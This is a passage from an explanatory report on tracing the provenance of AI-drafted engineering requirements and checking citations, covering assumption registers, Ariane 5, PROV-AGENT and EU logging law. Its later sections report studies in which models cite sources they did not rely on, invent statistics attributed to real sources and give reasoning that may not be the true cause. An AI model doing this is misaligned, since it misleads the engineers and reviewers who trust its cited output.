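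Models invent much less when they have a full source and must stay close to it. In *ReqGenX*, Ayon, Fahmi and colleagues (2026) had models split each section of seven existing requirements documents into single statements, then rewrite the statements as the kinds of notes that might have come before the document. Every statement kept an identifier linking it to its section. The instructions prohibited additions and allowed the model to return nothing, and a second model sent poor results back for revision. For most combinations of document and model, under 3% of the statements lacked support in the source.

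Omissions were a much larger problem. Depending on the document and the model, the statements covered between 35.6% and 93.5% of the source. A team that checks only for invented statements would miss these omissions, and a lost requirement can do as much damage as a false one. The source links also reach only as far as the document the pipeline is given. If that document were the controller's requirements draft, the pipeline would correctly link the 55 °C statement to the draft but would not trace where the draft got it.

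*On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code*, which reported 7 false requirements out of 114, falls between these conditions because the model had the code but still had to infer what the software was for. All three studies stop at the specification or the code written from it, so they measure how often invented requirements arise but not how many later stages one reaches before somebody notices it.

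### A register entry for the 55 °C figure

An assumption register is a list of everything the team currently believes without proof, with someone responsible for each entry. It can be a spreadsheet. When a model drafts the requirements, the team should fill in the register before the draft goes to the designers.

The first step is to split the draft into single claims. For example, "The controller shall operate up to 55 °C" contains two. It sets a requirement for the product, which the company can choose, and it implies that the air around the product won't get hotter than 55 °C. That implied claim about the site is either true or false, and it belongs in the register.

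Then somebody marks each claim as sourced, inferred or assumed. A claim is sourced if a person has opened the document or measurement record and found the value there. It is inferred if it follows from sourced claims by a calculation or argument that the team has kept. Everything else is assumed, including any value supported only by a model's output. One assumed input makes the result assumed, so the heat sink's 3 °C per watt stays an assumption for as long as the 55 °C figure does, even if the thermal engineer did the division correctly.

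A model can help find candidate sources, but a person should open them. *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (Dąbrowski, Mallya and colleagues, 2026) reports that model performance varied from moderate to high across five requirements tasks, including finding and explaining trace links. Moderate performance is good enough for suggesting where to look, but not for letting a model mark its own claims as sourced.

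Every assumption then gets an owner, a way to verify it and an expiry point. The owner should be a named person, because a department rarely telephones anyone. The expiry point is the last moment at which the project can go on without an answer, and it works best as an event that would make a mistake expensive, such as placing an order. The invented controller project might have written this:

| Field | Entry |
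|---|---|
| Assumption | The air around the controller never exceeds 55 °C |
| Origin of the value | Language model's requirements draft; the concept note gives no temperature |
| Status | Assumed |
| Owner | The engineer who requested the draft, by name |
| How to verify | Ask the site for last summer's cabinet temperatures; if it has none, log the air inside the closed cabinet through July with the pumps running |
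| Expiry point | Before anyone chooses the chip or orders the heat sink |
| What depends on it | Thermal calculation, choice of chip, chamber test, safety argument |
| If it is wrong | The chip overheats and the pumps stop |
| Reopen if | The site, the cabinet, its position in the sun or the chip's power changes |
| Wording allowed in the approved requirements | "The controller shall operate up to TBD °C" |

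The last line keeps the unsourced value out of the baseline, the formally approved version that everyone works from. TBD is more accurate than TBR here because nobody on the project has determined a value, and it also keeps the figure 55 out of a document that other people will copy from.

A phone call to the site would probably have resolved the entry and kept the error from leaving the requirements stage. Given the site's figure of 70 °C, the thermal engineer would have allowed a rise of (100 − 70) ÷ 15 = 2 degrees per watt and ordered a bigger heat sink. Or the team could have kept the 3-degree heat sink and bought the chip that tolerates 125 °C, which would have run at 115 °C.

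Projects often have to start before all the facts are known, so if a gate blocks unsourced values, an engineer with a deadline may type "engineering judgement" in the source field to get past it. Letting the baseline include an open TBD with an owner and an expiry point is better than demanding a completeness that people will fake. Engineering judgement can stay in the register if it is recorded under the name of the person who made it and its status remains "assumed".

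The register also can't hold an assumption that nobody has written down. If the draft had omitted temperature, there would have been no claim to mark. Onagh and Nayebi's results suggest going through specific questions alongside the draft, and the NASA checklist helps by listing manufacturing, transport, storage and operating conditions among the areas to check for missing requirements. For the controller, someone might ask what the highest air temperature in the cabinet is and who measured it.

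### Ariane 5: an assumption that used to be true

A source that is good for one product can be wrong for the next. On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, the Ariane 5 rocket veered off course after about 37 seconds and broke up. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the inertial reference system, the unit that measures the rocket's orientation and movement. Its software was practically the same as on Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

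Part of that software aligned the unit before launch and was of no use after liftoff. It kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of a requirement more than ten years old. On the earlier rockets, the requirement let the crew restart a countdown interrupted in its last seconds without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment, which they had done once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the function. The project kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software, presumably because nobody wanted to change something that worked.

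The alignment function calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which can't hold a value above 32,767. The engineers had found seven variables that could cause an error in conversions like this. They protected four and left three unprotected, including this one, because they reasoned that those three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That was true for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast, so the value went over the limit.

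The specification required the unit to shut down after any such error. The backup unit, running the same software, had shut down a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. The main computer then read diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that hadn't happened.

The Inquiry Board praised the programme for the completeness and traceability of its documents, so poor record keeping in general doesn't explain the accident. But the source code did not refer directly to the reason for leaving the variables unprotected, and the volume of paperwork effectively hid the assumption from outside reviewers, though not on purpose. Several partners, at different levels of the contract, had agreed to the assumption together.

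They had also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the requirements for the unit. According to the Inquiry Board, this was the main reason nobody tested the unit against that trajectory, although a ground test with simulated signals was feasible and would have exposed the fault. Later, the team replaced the real units with software models in simulations of the whole flight, partly on the grounds that the units had already passed qualification on their own. The omission from the requirements therefore carried over into the tests, as it did in the controller's chamber test at 55 °C.

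A gate that required only a source would have let the Ariane assumption through. The "reopen if" field is meant to catch such cases. For the unprotected variable, it might have read "reopen if the rocket's trajectory changes", a condition the new rocket would have met from the first day. Someone would still have had to read the entry, and it probably also needed a single owner, since the original decision was shared. Drafting with a language model makes this kind of mistake easier, because a model given last year's specification can copy a value along with its genuine source.

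Several of the Inquiry Board's recommendations amount to keeping such a register. The Board told the programme to identify every implicit assumption that the code and its justification documents made about values from the equipment, to include trajectory data in specifications and test requirements, and to give the justification documents the same attention as the code. It also wanted outside reviewers to examine the substance of arguments instead of confirming that checks had been done. The European Space Agency (ESA) accepted all the recommendations. In its statement on the inquiry, *Ariane 501* (1996), ESA promised that equipment teams would tell system engineers how their units behave, including when they fail, and that system engineers would tell equipment teams how the rocket uses those units in flight.

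## Recording what models, tools and people did at each stage

An assumption register covers only the values that someone noticed and wrote down. The engineer who asked for the requirements draft knows today that a model supplied the 55 °C figure, but may have left the company by the time the pumps stop. If software and people record what they do as they work, others can later find out where the figure came from.

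### Entities, activities and agents

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published a widely used format for such records, *PROV-DM* (2013). Its basic concepts are entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car or an idea. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for what happened and can be a person, an organization or running software, so the thermal engineer and a language model both count as agents.

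The W3C standard names the relations between entities, activities and agents in the past tense because they record what has already happened. An activity *used* an entity, an entity *was generated by* an activity, and one entity *was derived from* another. An agent can also have *acted on behalf of* another, as when a model writes a draft for an engineer. The engineer keeps some responsibility for the result, though W3C does not specify how much.

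The history of the 55 °C figure looks like this as a chain of activities:

| Activity | Used | Generated | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting requirements | Concept note, engineer's prompt | "The controller shall operate up to 55 °C" | Language model, on behalf of the engineer |
| Thermal calculation | The 55 °C line, the chip's 15 W and 100 °C limit | Limit of 3 °C per watt | Thermal engineer |
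| Ordering | Limit of 3 °C per watt | Heat sink order | Thermal engineer |
| Chamber test | The 55 °C line, the controller | Test report: passed | Test engineer |
| Writing the safety argument | Test report | "Testing has shown that the controller works at its maximum operating temperature" | Author of the safety argument |

These records show that the heat sink order was derived from the limit of 3 °C per watt, which was itself derived from the 55 °C line. A text search for "55" misses the order.

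The first row shows that drafting used the concept note and generated the 55 °C line, but not that the line came from the note, which gives no temperature. A derivation requires use and generation, but W3C warns that these aren't enough to establish one. In its example, a painter mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas, so the painting isn't derived from that paint. The standard doesn't specify how to decide whether something is a derivation. If a program adds a derivation link for every input, it will wrongly record the concept note as a source of the 55 °C figure.

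Because an entity has fixed aspects, a changed document is a new entity. If someone corrects the line to 70 °C, the new version is a *revision* of the old one, and the heat sink order stays linked to the old one, so the team can see that the order is out of date. The standard also has relations for *quotation*, which covers copied text, and *primary source*, which covers material produced by people with direct knowledge, such as the site's own temperature log. A set of records can also have its own provenance, which lets a reader tell whether software wrote an entry at the time or a manager typed it in a year later.

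### What PROV-AGENT adds

W3C's general format has no specific types for prompts or model calls, and treats them like any other entity or activity. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) defines types for both. When an agent runs a tool, the system records the tool's inputs and outputs. If the tool calls a language model, the system links the tool run to a record of that call, which includes the prompt, response, model name, provider, and settings such as the one that controls how random the answers are. The system records simulations, sensor readings and other ordinary steps in the same graph. Some agent frameworks already store prompts and responses, but usually apart from the rest of the work, which makes it hard to trace a bad response into a later calculation.

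A programmer records a tool by adding one line above its code and wrapping the model it calls. The first version stores only an ID and a name for the agent, although the format can also hold the model and tool versions.

The researchers applied the system to a metal 3D-printing process under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Sensors measure each printed layer, a supercomputer simulates and scores the options for the next layers, and an agent that calls GPT-4o in the cloud chooses one. Each choice is an input to the next, and a print can have thousands of layers, so a single mistake could affect many later layers.

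Souza and colleagues list five questions that the records can answer:

- What led to this decision, back to the first sensor reading?
- Which options and scores did the agent have at layer 2, and what reasoning did it give?
- What were the prompt and response behind a surprising decision?
- Which later steps did a decision influence?
- Where did wrong data come from, and where did it go?

Their evaluation demonstrates that records from equipment beside the printer, a cloud service and a supercomputer can form one searchable graph. They used a workflow that imitates the real one because the live link between the sensors and the simulation was unfinished. They give no figures for how complete the records were or how much the recording slowed the work, and they didn't test whether it helped anyone find an error faster.

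The answer about influence can also include decisions that would have been the same anyway. The query follows the links from each decision to the next, and since every decision uses the previous one as input, it returns all the later layers. The answer about reasoning is only the model's own account, which may not be the real reason for its choice.

For the controller, the most useful records would be the prompt and response. The stored prompt contains the concept note but no temperature, and the stored response contains "55 °C", so anyone comparing them can see that the number first appeared in the model's output.

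### Available, used or supporting

A document linked to a result may have been available when the result was produced, may have influenced it, or may support it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, shows that each of these relationships needs a different kind of evidence.

Software can automatically log which documents were available at a step. W3C's *used* relation establishes little more than that, since it marks the moment from which an entity could have affected an activity. To find out whether a document did influence a result, someone has to rerun the step with the document changed or removed and see whether the result changes. A more detailed log can't replace this test. Models can also answer the same prompt differently, so one rerun per document may not be enough, and most teams will want to do this only for important claims. Whether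 a document supports a claim depends only on their content, so someone must check that separately by comparing the two.

Suppose the engineer had also given the model a 40-page site survey that reported 70 °C in the cabinet on page 31, and the model had ignored it. The log would list the survey as an input. Reruns without it would still produce 55 °C, so it had no influence, and its content contradicts the requirement. A designer who saw only the list of inputs could reasonably think the requirement was based on the survey. Conversely, if the cabinet really did peak at 55 °C, a temperature record that nobody opened would support the figure without having influenced it.

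The survey also recommends recording whether the software captured each link during the work, a person or model inferred it afterwards, or the agent declared it, for example by citing a source. Declared links are the weakest. For a team that must explain an agent's actions to an auditor, the survey recommends logging each step and spending the rest of the budget on the ability to rerun steps and on people who use agreed rules to judge whether evidence supports a claim. Logging every token costs more and provides neither the ability to rerun steps nor those judgments.

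Even a genuine derivation doesn't show that a result is correct. The heat sink limit was derived from the 55 °C line by a correct division, but the derivation link would look the same if the thermal engineer had mistakenly written 4 °C per watt. In the Boeing example, a provenance record would have shown an unbroken chain from the final report to the first agent's wrong figure. That chain would help someone who already suspected the figure, but a reviewer who took a complete chain as a sign of quality would trust the figure more.

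The same problem can affect tools that look for evidence automatically. Saxena, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) argue in *ProvenanceTrace* that when records link a whole answer to a whole document, reviewers must find the passage behind each statement themselves. Their system splits an answer into single claims and searches for evidence for each. They tried it on a financial workflow in which an orchestrator directs eight agents. The workflow's 840 runs produced 23,093 claims, about 27 per run, and the system classified 87.4% of them as supported.

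A language model judged the claims, and the researchers haven't yet compared its verdicts with people's. The source of the evidence matters more for early errors, because it came from the agents' own data and logs, which can include text that earlier agents generated. If the first agent writes down a wrong figure, the system may find that figure in the data or logs and mark the final claim as supported. A search for evidence should therefore leave out anything that a model in the same pipeline wrote.

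### Whether a reader can trust the record

One organization often keeps the record that another needs to rely on. If the pumps stop, the site's owner may want to see how the supplier arrived at 55 °C, but the supplier holds the files.

The operator of a system can edit, shorten or reorder the entries in a plain log. This hardly matters to developers debugging their own agent, but it matters a lot in a dispute. A tamper-evident log reveals such changes. A common method gives each entry a short code, called a hash, calculated from its content and the previous entry's hash. Changing an old entry then breaks the match with everything after it. The operator could still recalculate the whole chain, so someone outside the company should hold a copy of the latest hash. An attested record also carries proof of its origin that an outsider can check, typically a digital signature from a person, organization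 or device that the outsider trusts.

In their survey, Wang and colleagues found none of these protections in the published descriptions of the tracing systems they compared, including PROV-AGENT. They gathered sources by following citations from 15 starting works, so they may have missed systems that have these protections.

A signed copy of the requirements draft would prove that the model's output contained "55 °C" on a certain date, but not that the figure was right.

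### A minimum record for each handoff

Most projects don't need a full graph of every step. They do need enough at each handoff for the next person to see what they are relying on. For the controller's requirements draft, that might be:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item and version | Requirements draft, version 1, with date and hash |
| Inputs | Concept note, version 2; the full prompt |
| Model and settings | Provider, exact model version, randomness setting, any standing instructions |
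| Tool results | None: the model ran no searches and opened no other files |
| Human edits | The engineer reworded two lines and left the 55 °C line unchanged |
| Approval | Name, date and version approved; checked wording and completeness, did not check values against the site |

Entering "None" under tool results shows the designers that the model didn't look the temperature up anywhere, whereas a blank field could also mean that nobody filled it in.

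The team should keep the model's original output as well as the approved version. Otherwise nobody can tell later whether 55 °C came from the model or from the engineer who edited the draft. PROV-AGENT mainly records what agents and software do, but Souza and colleagues point to PROV-DfA, an earlier extension of W3C's format that covers people's actions in a workflow.

The approval entry should state what the approver checked. If it contains only a signature, people downstream are likely to assume that the approver checked the values, when in this case the approver checked the wording. Software can fill in most of the other fields, which is important because people seldom keep such records voluntarily, but only the approver can say what they checked before signing.

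### Storage, privacy and lost links

A record can describe a whole run, a single step, a tool call, one value passed to a tool, a claim or a token. Finer records make errors easier to locate, but they take more storage and more work to interpret. A requirements draft and its prompt are short enough to keep in full. For an agent that takes thousands of steps, a team might keep the complete text at handoffs and only a brief entry for each step in between.

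Prompts and tool results can also contain personal data, confidential documents and passwords. To avoid copying these into the record, teams can store a reference instead. W3C's format allows a record to identify a restricted document without reproducing it, and PROV-AGENT can point to large files kept elsewhere. If somebody overwrites the file, the reference no longer leads to the original content, so it needs to include a version number and preferably a hash.

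Deleting private material conflicts with protecting the log, because a tamper-evident system will flag the deletion. The survey suggests protecting only the record's structure, meaning which items exist, how they connect and in what order. An outsider could then detect a missing entry without reading the contents. But the deleted text may be what an auditor needs to see, and Wang and colleagues leave this problem open.

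Copying and pasting is the most common way to lose a link. When someone moves the 55 °C line into a slide deck, the text arrives without its history. Summaries do more damage because they merge and reword statements until a text search no longer finds the original. The survey describes tracing claims through such changes as an unsolved problem for long agent runs. Agents that keep notes between sessions have a similar weakness. Tools that track a stored note's influence work from outside the memory system, and their results don't last beyond the session. An agent that retrieves the note a week later gets the figure without its history.

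A simple precaution is to put the identifier and status in the sentence itself, for example "R12 (assumed): the controller shall operate up to 55 °C", so that both are copied with the text. People and models that write summaries can be instructed to keep the identifier beside every number, and a gate can reject numbers that lack one. The gate won't catch a summary that replaces the number with "suitable for desert conditions".

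### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to keep logs. The duty starts on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into certain products that EU law already regulates. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 respectively. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national oversight. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

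The main rule is *Article 12* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), which requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and allow the provider and the organization using the system to monitor it. The AAI Institute notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record for these purposes.

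Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which reference database the system searched, which input data produced a match, and who verified the result. *Record-Keeping*, a draft compliance guide from the company BAUER GROUP, wrongly lists almost the same four items as requirements for every high-risk system.

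According to the same guide, organizations using a high-risk system must keep its logs for at least six months. In the controller project, sixteen months might pass between the requirements draft and the failure, so a log kept for only the minimum period would be deleted before anyone had a reason to read it.

The Act probably wouldn't require a log in that project. Article 12 covers the operation of high-risk AI systems, and the controller contains no AI. Using a general-purpose language model to draft a list of requirements is also unlikely to count as high-risk. The supplier could therefore comply with Article 12 without keeping the prompt that produced the 55 °C line.

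## Checking that a cited source supports the claim

If nobody kept the prompt, a person reading the requirements draft has to judge the 55 °C figure from the document itself. Suppose the engineer had asked the model to add sources, and the line now cited a guide to industrial electronics (also invented for this example). In this scenario, the guide exists and page 12 lists 55 °C as a common rating for controllers, but it contains nothing about how hot a steel cabinet gets in the desert. The model chose the guide only after writing the number. Many reviewers would accept the line once they found the figure on page 12.

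### Four questions about a citation

A reviewer can ask four questions about the citations in a document:

- Does the source exist?
- Does it support the claim beside it?
- Does every claim that needs a source have one?
- Did the model rely on the source, or did it already have an answer and look for something to attach?

Researchers use "faithfulness" for both the second question and the fourth, which makes their results easy to misread. Separate terms are clearer. A source supports a claim if its content backs the claim, and a model relies on a source if the source influenced what the model wrote. The guide exists, but it supports only a statement about common ratings, and the model did not rely on it.

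Existence is the easiest of the four to check, and invented references are becoming more common. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarizes a *Lancet* study that found a fabricated reference in about one in 2,828 biomedical papers from 2023 and one in 277 from early 2026. Invented references have also appeared in government documents. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3–13% of the web addresses cited by commercial models and research agents were fabricated.

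A failed lookup doesn't prove a source is fake, because databases miss some real publications. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), which examined computing education research, started with 464 candidate references and confirmed by hand that 30 were fabricated.

### Precision and recall for five claims

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) turned the questions about support and missing sources into two scores that many later papers use. Its benchmark, ALCE, gives a model a question and a set of 100-word passages, which the model cites by number in its answer. A second model then checks whether the cited passages entail each statement, meaning the statement must be true if the passages are.

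Citation recall is the share of statements that are fully supported by their cited passages taken together. A statement with no citation scores zero. Citation precision is the share of citations that help support their statements. A citation fails if its statement isn't fully supported. It also fails if its passage can't support the statement alone and the other citations support the statement without it.

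Here is an invented paragraph of five claims about the controller, with its citations:

| Claim | Cited sources and what they contain | Full support? | Citations that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The cabinet reached 70 °C last July | [1] site log: 70 °C in July | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| 2. The chip gives off 15 watts and tolerates 100 °C | [2] test report: 15 watts; [3] datasheet: 100 °C | Yes, together | 2 of 2 |
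| 3. The outdoor air reached 48 °C that month | [4] weather record: 48 °C; [1] site log: cabinet temperatures only | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| 4. White paint would cool the cabinet by 10 degrees | [5] brochure: white paint helps, no figure | No | 0 of 1 |
| 5. The pumps draw most power in the afternoon | None | No | None to count |

Three of the five claims have full support, so recall is 60%. Four of the six citations pass, so precision is 67%. Claim 2 needs both of its documents for support, so both pass. In claim 3, the weather record is enough and the site log adds nothing.

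The precision rule can unfairly fail a source that supports only part of a claim. If claim 2 also cited a project summary containing both figures, the datasheet would fail even though it confirms one of them. The automatic judge also agreed with people less often on precision (77.6% of cases) than on recall (85.1%).

Neither score measures the quality of the answer. Gao and colleagues point out that a system could copy the top search result, cite it, and score almost perfectly. The cited source can also be wrong, or it can be another model's summary of something that was wrong.

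The scores also don't show whether the writer found the best sources. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) measured citation support and source finding separately. A small model wrote cited briefs on 63 research questions, each taken from a real paper whose reference list served as the answer key. When the model saw 1,500 characters of each source instead of 400, the share of cited claims with support rose from 45% to 58%. But it still cited only about 40% of the papers on the reference lists, mostly because its search had missed the others. An automated judge did the scoring. Showing the model more of the electronics guide might have prevented a bad citation about the controller, but it wouldn't have led the model to the site's temperature log.

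### Citations that come after the answer

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) sets three conditions for a faithful citation: the model had the document, the document supports the statement, and the document influenced the statement. If a model answers from memory and then looks for a supporting document, the citation fails the third condition. The paper calls this post-rationalization. Readers can't detect it from the finished text, which may be the same either way.

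They tested for it in Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to write cited answers. The model answered questions using five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then copied a few words from one of its cited statements to the end of a different passage and asked again. The added words gave the model no real reason to cite the altered passage.

The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but the model had not cited it before, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. The paper's headline figure of "up to 57%" is the highest of these three rates, so it shouldn't be read as a general rate of unfaithful citation.

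Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller open model and added a control in which they planted nothing. The control showed that counting every citation of the altered passage is misleading in the third condition. That condition uses only passages that the model cites anyway, so the rate is already 100% without planted words. For relevant passages that the model had not cited, the planted words led the model to cite them in about one case in seven on two sets of Wikipedia questions, in 9.1% on a third, and in 2.9% on web text. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. After the researchers added four words of its answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary.

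Three agents trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers did no better, presumably because their training didn't reward citing the right passage. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another explanation for all these results. The altered passage does contain the planted words, so a model that cites it may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages.

A more direct test is to change the fact in the source passages. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took a value that appeared in both a model's answer and the passages, usually a date, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. A model that reports the false value has used the passages, while one that repeats the original has used its memory. Across six open models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could classify came from memory. The rate depends on how implausible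 the false value is. For one model, it was 4.6% when the date moved by two to five years and 16.3% when it moved by more than a century. The four larger models attached citations to at least 89% of the claims that came from memory, about as often as they did to claims that came from the passages.

Abbas and colleagues also found that automated support checkers did no better than chance at identifying claims that models had made from memory. They attribute this to models choosing citations that agree with what they have written. That explains ordinary use well, because the passage and the model's memory usually match. But in this test the edited passages contradicted the remembered values, and a competent support checker should have detected that, so the result is partly evidence that the checkers were weak.

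In about a quarter of its cases, the largest model tested gave a more useful answer that included the source's false value, the value from its memory, and a warning that the source looked wrong.

How much reliance matters depends on how the reader will use the answer. Someone ordering a heat sink needs only a temperature that the site's log supports, whether or not the model opened the log. Reliance matters more when people expect the answer to change with the source. If the company replaces last year's log with this year's and reruns the draft, a model working from memory may produce the old number with a citation to the new file. Reliance also matters when a citation is supposed to explain a decision. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) describes how a model can cite a real and accurate legal authority that its verdict doesn't depend on, so a lawyer could show that the authority doesn't apply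 without changing the verdict.

For most reviews, then, support should come first, with reruns to test reliance kept for a few important claims.

### Testing each agent against its own inputs

In a team of agents, a claim and its citation can pass through several handoffs, and either can be lost or altered before reaching the report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, developed a way to identify the agent responsible. They compare each agent's output only with the inputs it received, which they assume are correct, so an agent that accurately repeats another agent's false statement passes the check.

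They first collect everything the agent received and wrote, split the output into sentences, and drop those that need no citation. For each remaining sentence, a judge model (GPT-5 mini) works through these steps:

1. It copies out every passage in the inputs that supports the sentence, and software confirms that the wording is exact. If the passages don't fully support the sentence, the mistake is a *hallucination*.
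2. It works out which citations belong to each of those passages.
3. It sets aside the passages that have no citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the mistake is *uncited input reliance*: the agent used information that had already lost its source.
4. It identifies the citations that belong to the sentence itself. If there are none, the mistake is *uncited output*.
5. It keeps only the passages whose citations all appear with the sentence. If these aren't enough to support it, the mistake is *insufficient citations*. Otherwise the sentence is correct.

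In one example, a researcher agent's note about Berkshire Hathaway cited the company's 1992 shareholder letter. The orchestrator paraphrased the note and left out the citation. The statement was still accurate, but a reader could no longer check it.

Hirsch and colleagues applied the method to three open-source research systems on 20 tasks from DeepResearch Bench, a public set of research questions. They sampled up to ten sentences per agent on each task. The table gives the share of sampled items with a mistake:

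| Agent | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |
| Reporter, which drafts chapters | No such agent | 61.6% | No such agent |
| Planner | 22.0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Researcher, which writes notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Searcher's summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Searcher's word-for-word extracts | 3.8% | 6.4% | Not tested |

The agents with low error rates all handle one document at a time. AI-Q's search summaries combine several documents, and 62.0% of the sampled summary sentences had a mistake. The model behind each agent probably matters too. TrajectoryKit uses one small model throughout, and its orchestrator often attributed invented statistics to sources that didn't contain them. The study can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of combining documents, because the systems differ in both.

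Hirsch and colleagues also traced faulty sentences in the final reports back to the agent that introduced them. In AI-Q, 84.7% of these errors began at the orchestrator, although its mistake rate was less than half the researcher's. About 30% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations.

The tracing method makes this result more likely because it starts with the orchestrator and moves to earlier agents only if the orchestrator passes the test. If a researcher agent invents something and the orchestrator drops the citation, the orchestrator is assigned the whole error. So the 84.7% is a good guide to where a fix would improve the report, but it probably understates how much false information entered earlier.

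Some errors reached the reader. In one AI-Q run, a search summary included the claim that a new US Space Force office would share its tracking data with civilian users, which appeared in none of the retrieved pages. The researcher repeated the claim and cited those pages. The orchestrator shortened it and kept the citations, so after two handoffs the error reached the reader with links to real articles about the right office.

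The judge also makes errors. On 50 sentences from AI-Q, 76% of its verdicts matched the label that people had agreed on. That is accurate enough to tell a mistake rate of 3.8% from one of 70.8%, but not 46.6% from 50.0%. Nobody checked the judge against human labels for the other two systems.

The results suggested two changes to AI-Q. One gave the orchestrator word-for-word extracts from the sources instead of the researcher's notes. The other added "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations" to the orchestrator's prompt. On 50 tasks, citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% with the extracts and 69.6% with the new line, and the quality of the reports hardly changed. Each average has a standard error of three to four points, so a gain of about five points could be partly luck, but both changes are easy enough to try anyway.

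### Why automated checkers disagree

Checking by hand whether sources support claims is slow, so most studies and many products use a model instead. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared five automated checkers on the same cited answers about scientific papers. The most lenient checker flagged about 3% of citations as unsupported, and the strictest flagged up to about 18%.

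On 300 cited sentences, three of the checkers largely agreed about which citations were good, but when one flagged a citation, another accepted it 60–80% of the time. Averaging their verdicts wouldn't help much, since the average would be no better grounded in the truth than the individual verdicts.

Checkers disagree mostly because they require different amounts of evidence. Whether a brochure saying that white paint "helps" supports a claim about cooling, for example, is partly a matter of judgement. On scientific claims that people had already labelled, the most lenient checker accepted 90% of the good citations but caught only 54% of the bad ones. The strictest caught 97% of the bad ones but accepted only 25% of the good ones, so the high error rate it reports consists largely of false alarms. A checker that reads only the beginning of a long passage will also report several times as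 many unsupported citations, because it can miss evidence that comes later.

GPT-4o was one of the five checkers, and newer models may be better at telling good citations from bad. They would still have to decide how much of a claim a source must back up to count as supporting it. A published support rate therefore means little unless it is reported with the checker's name and rules.

### What a guaranteed catch rate promises

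Goo and colleagues propose using human labels to measure how many bad citations a checker misses, then adjusting the checker to keep that number low. The method, split conformal calibration, works with any checker that scores each citation, where a low score means the source probably doesn't support the claim.

A checker can set its threshold using n citations that people have judged unsupported, with their scores sorted from lowest to highest. To miss at most a share α of unsupported citations, it uses the k-th score as the threshold, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. It then flags every new citation that scores at or below the threshold.

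With 25 bad citations and a target of 90%, k is 26 × 0.9 = 23.4, which rounds up to 24. If a new bad citation is of the same kind as the 25 old ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of 26 positions among theirs. The chance that it falls at or below the 24th score is therefore at least 24 ÷ 26, or about 92%. This holds for small samples and any distribution of scores, which is why statisticians call it a finite-sample guarantee. Using the 90th percentile of the 25 scores instead would catch only about 85% of bad citations, according to the paper's simulations.

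The important assumption is that old and new bad citations are exchangeable, meaning they are the same kind of thing. When they aren't, a checker can miss most of the new ones. Goo and colleagues set a checker's threshold using easy cases, in which the cited passage came from the right paper but had little to do with the claim. The checker caught 90% of similar cases, but only 37% of 71 harder ones, in which the passage was on the right topic but didn't support the claim. To catch 90% of the harder cases, it would have had to flag about 46% of all citations in use, so many that a team might as well read them all.

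They recommend labelling at least 200 flagged citations from the system in question. A random sample would be safer, because flagged citations exclude the bad ones that the checker missed, which sets the threshold too low. The n in the formula counts only bad citations, so if one citation in ten is bad, 200 random labels give an n of about 20.

### How often research tools' citations hold up

AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit were the three top-ranked open-source systems on DeepResearch Bench in May 2026. In their reports on the 20 tasks, the cited sources supported 58.7% of AI-Q's statements that needed a citation, 28.5% of MS-Agent's and 7.1% of TrajectoryKit's. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the number of an internal note, which is useless to a reader.

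*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* quotes citation accuracy of 78% for OpenAI Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search, from a 2025 benchmark. OpenAI and Anthropic have released much stronger models since, so these older figures are weak evidence of how accurately today's products cite sources.

They also measure something different from the open-source figures. Citation accuracy covers only claims that have a citation, whereas recall counts missing citations as failures. On 50 tasks, the original AI-Q had a citation precision of 87.6% but a recall of 64.5%. A buyer comparing tools should ask which measure a supplier is quoting.

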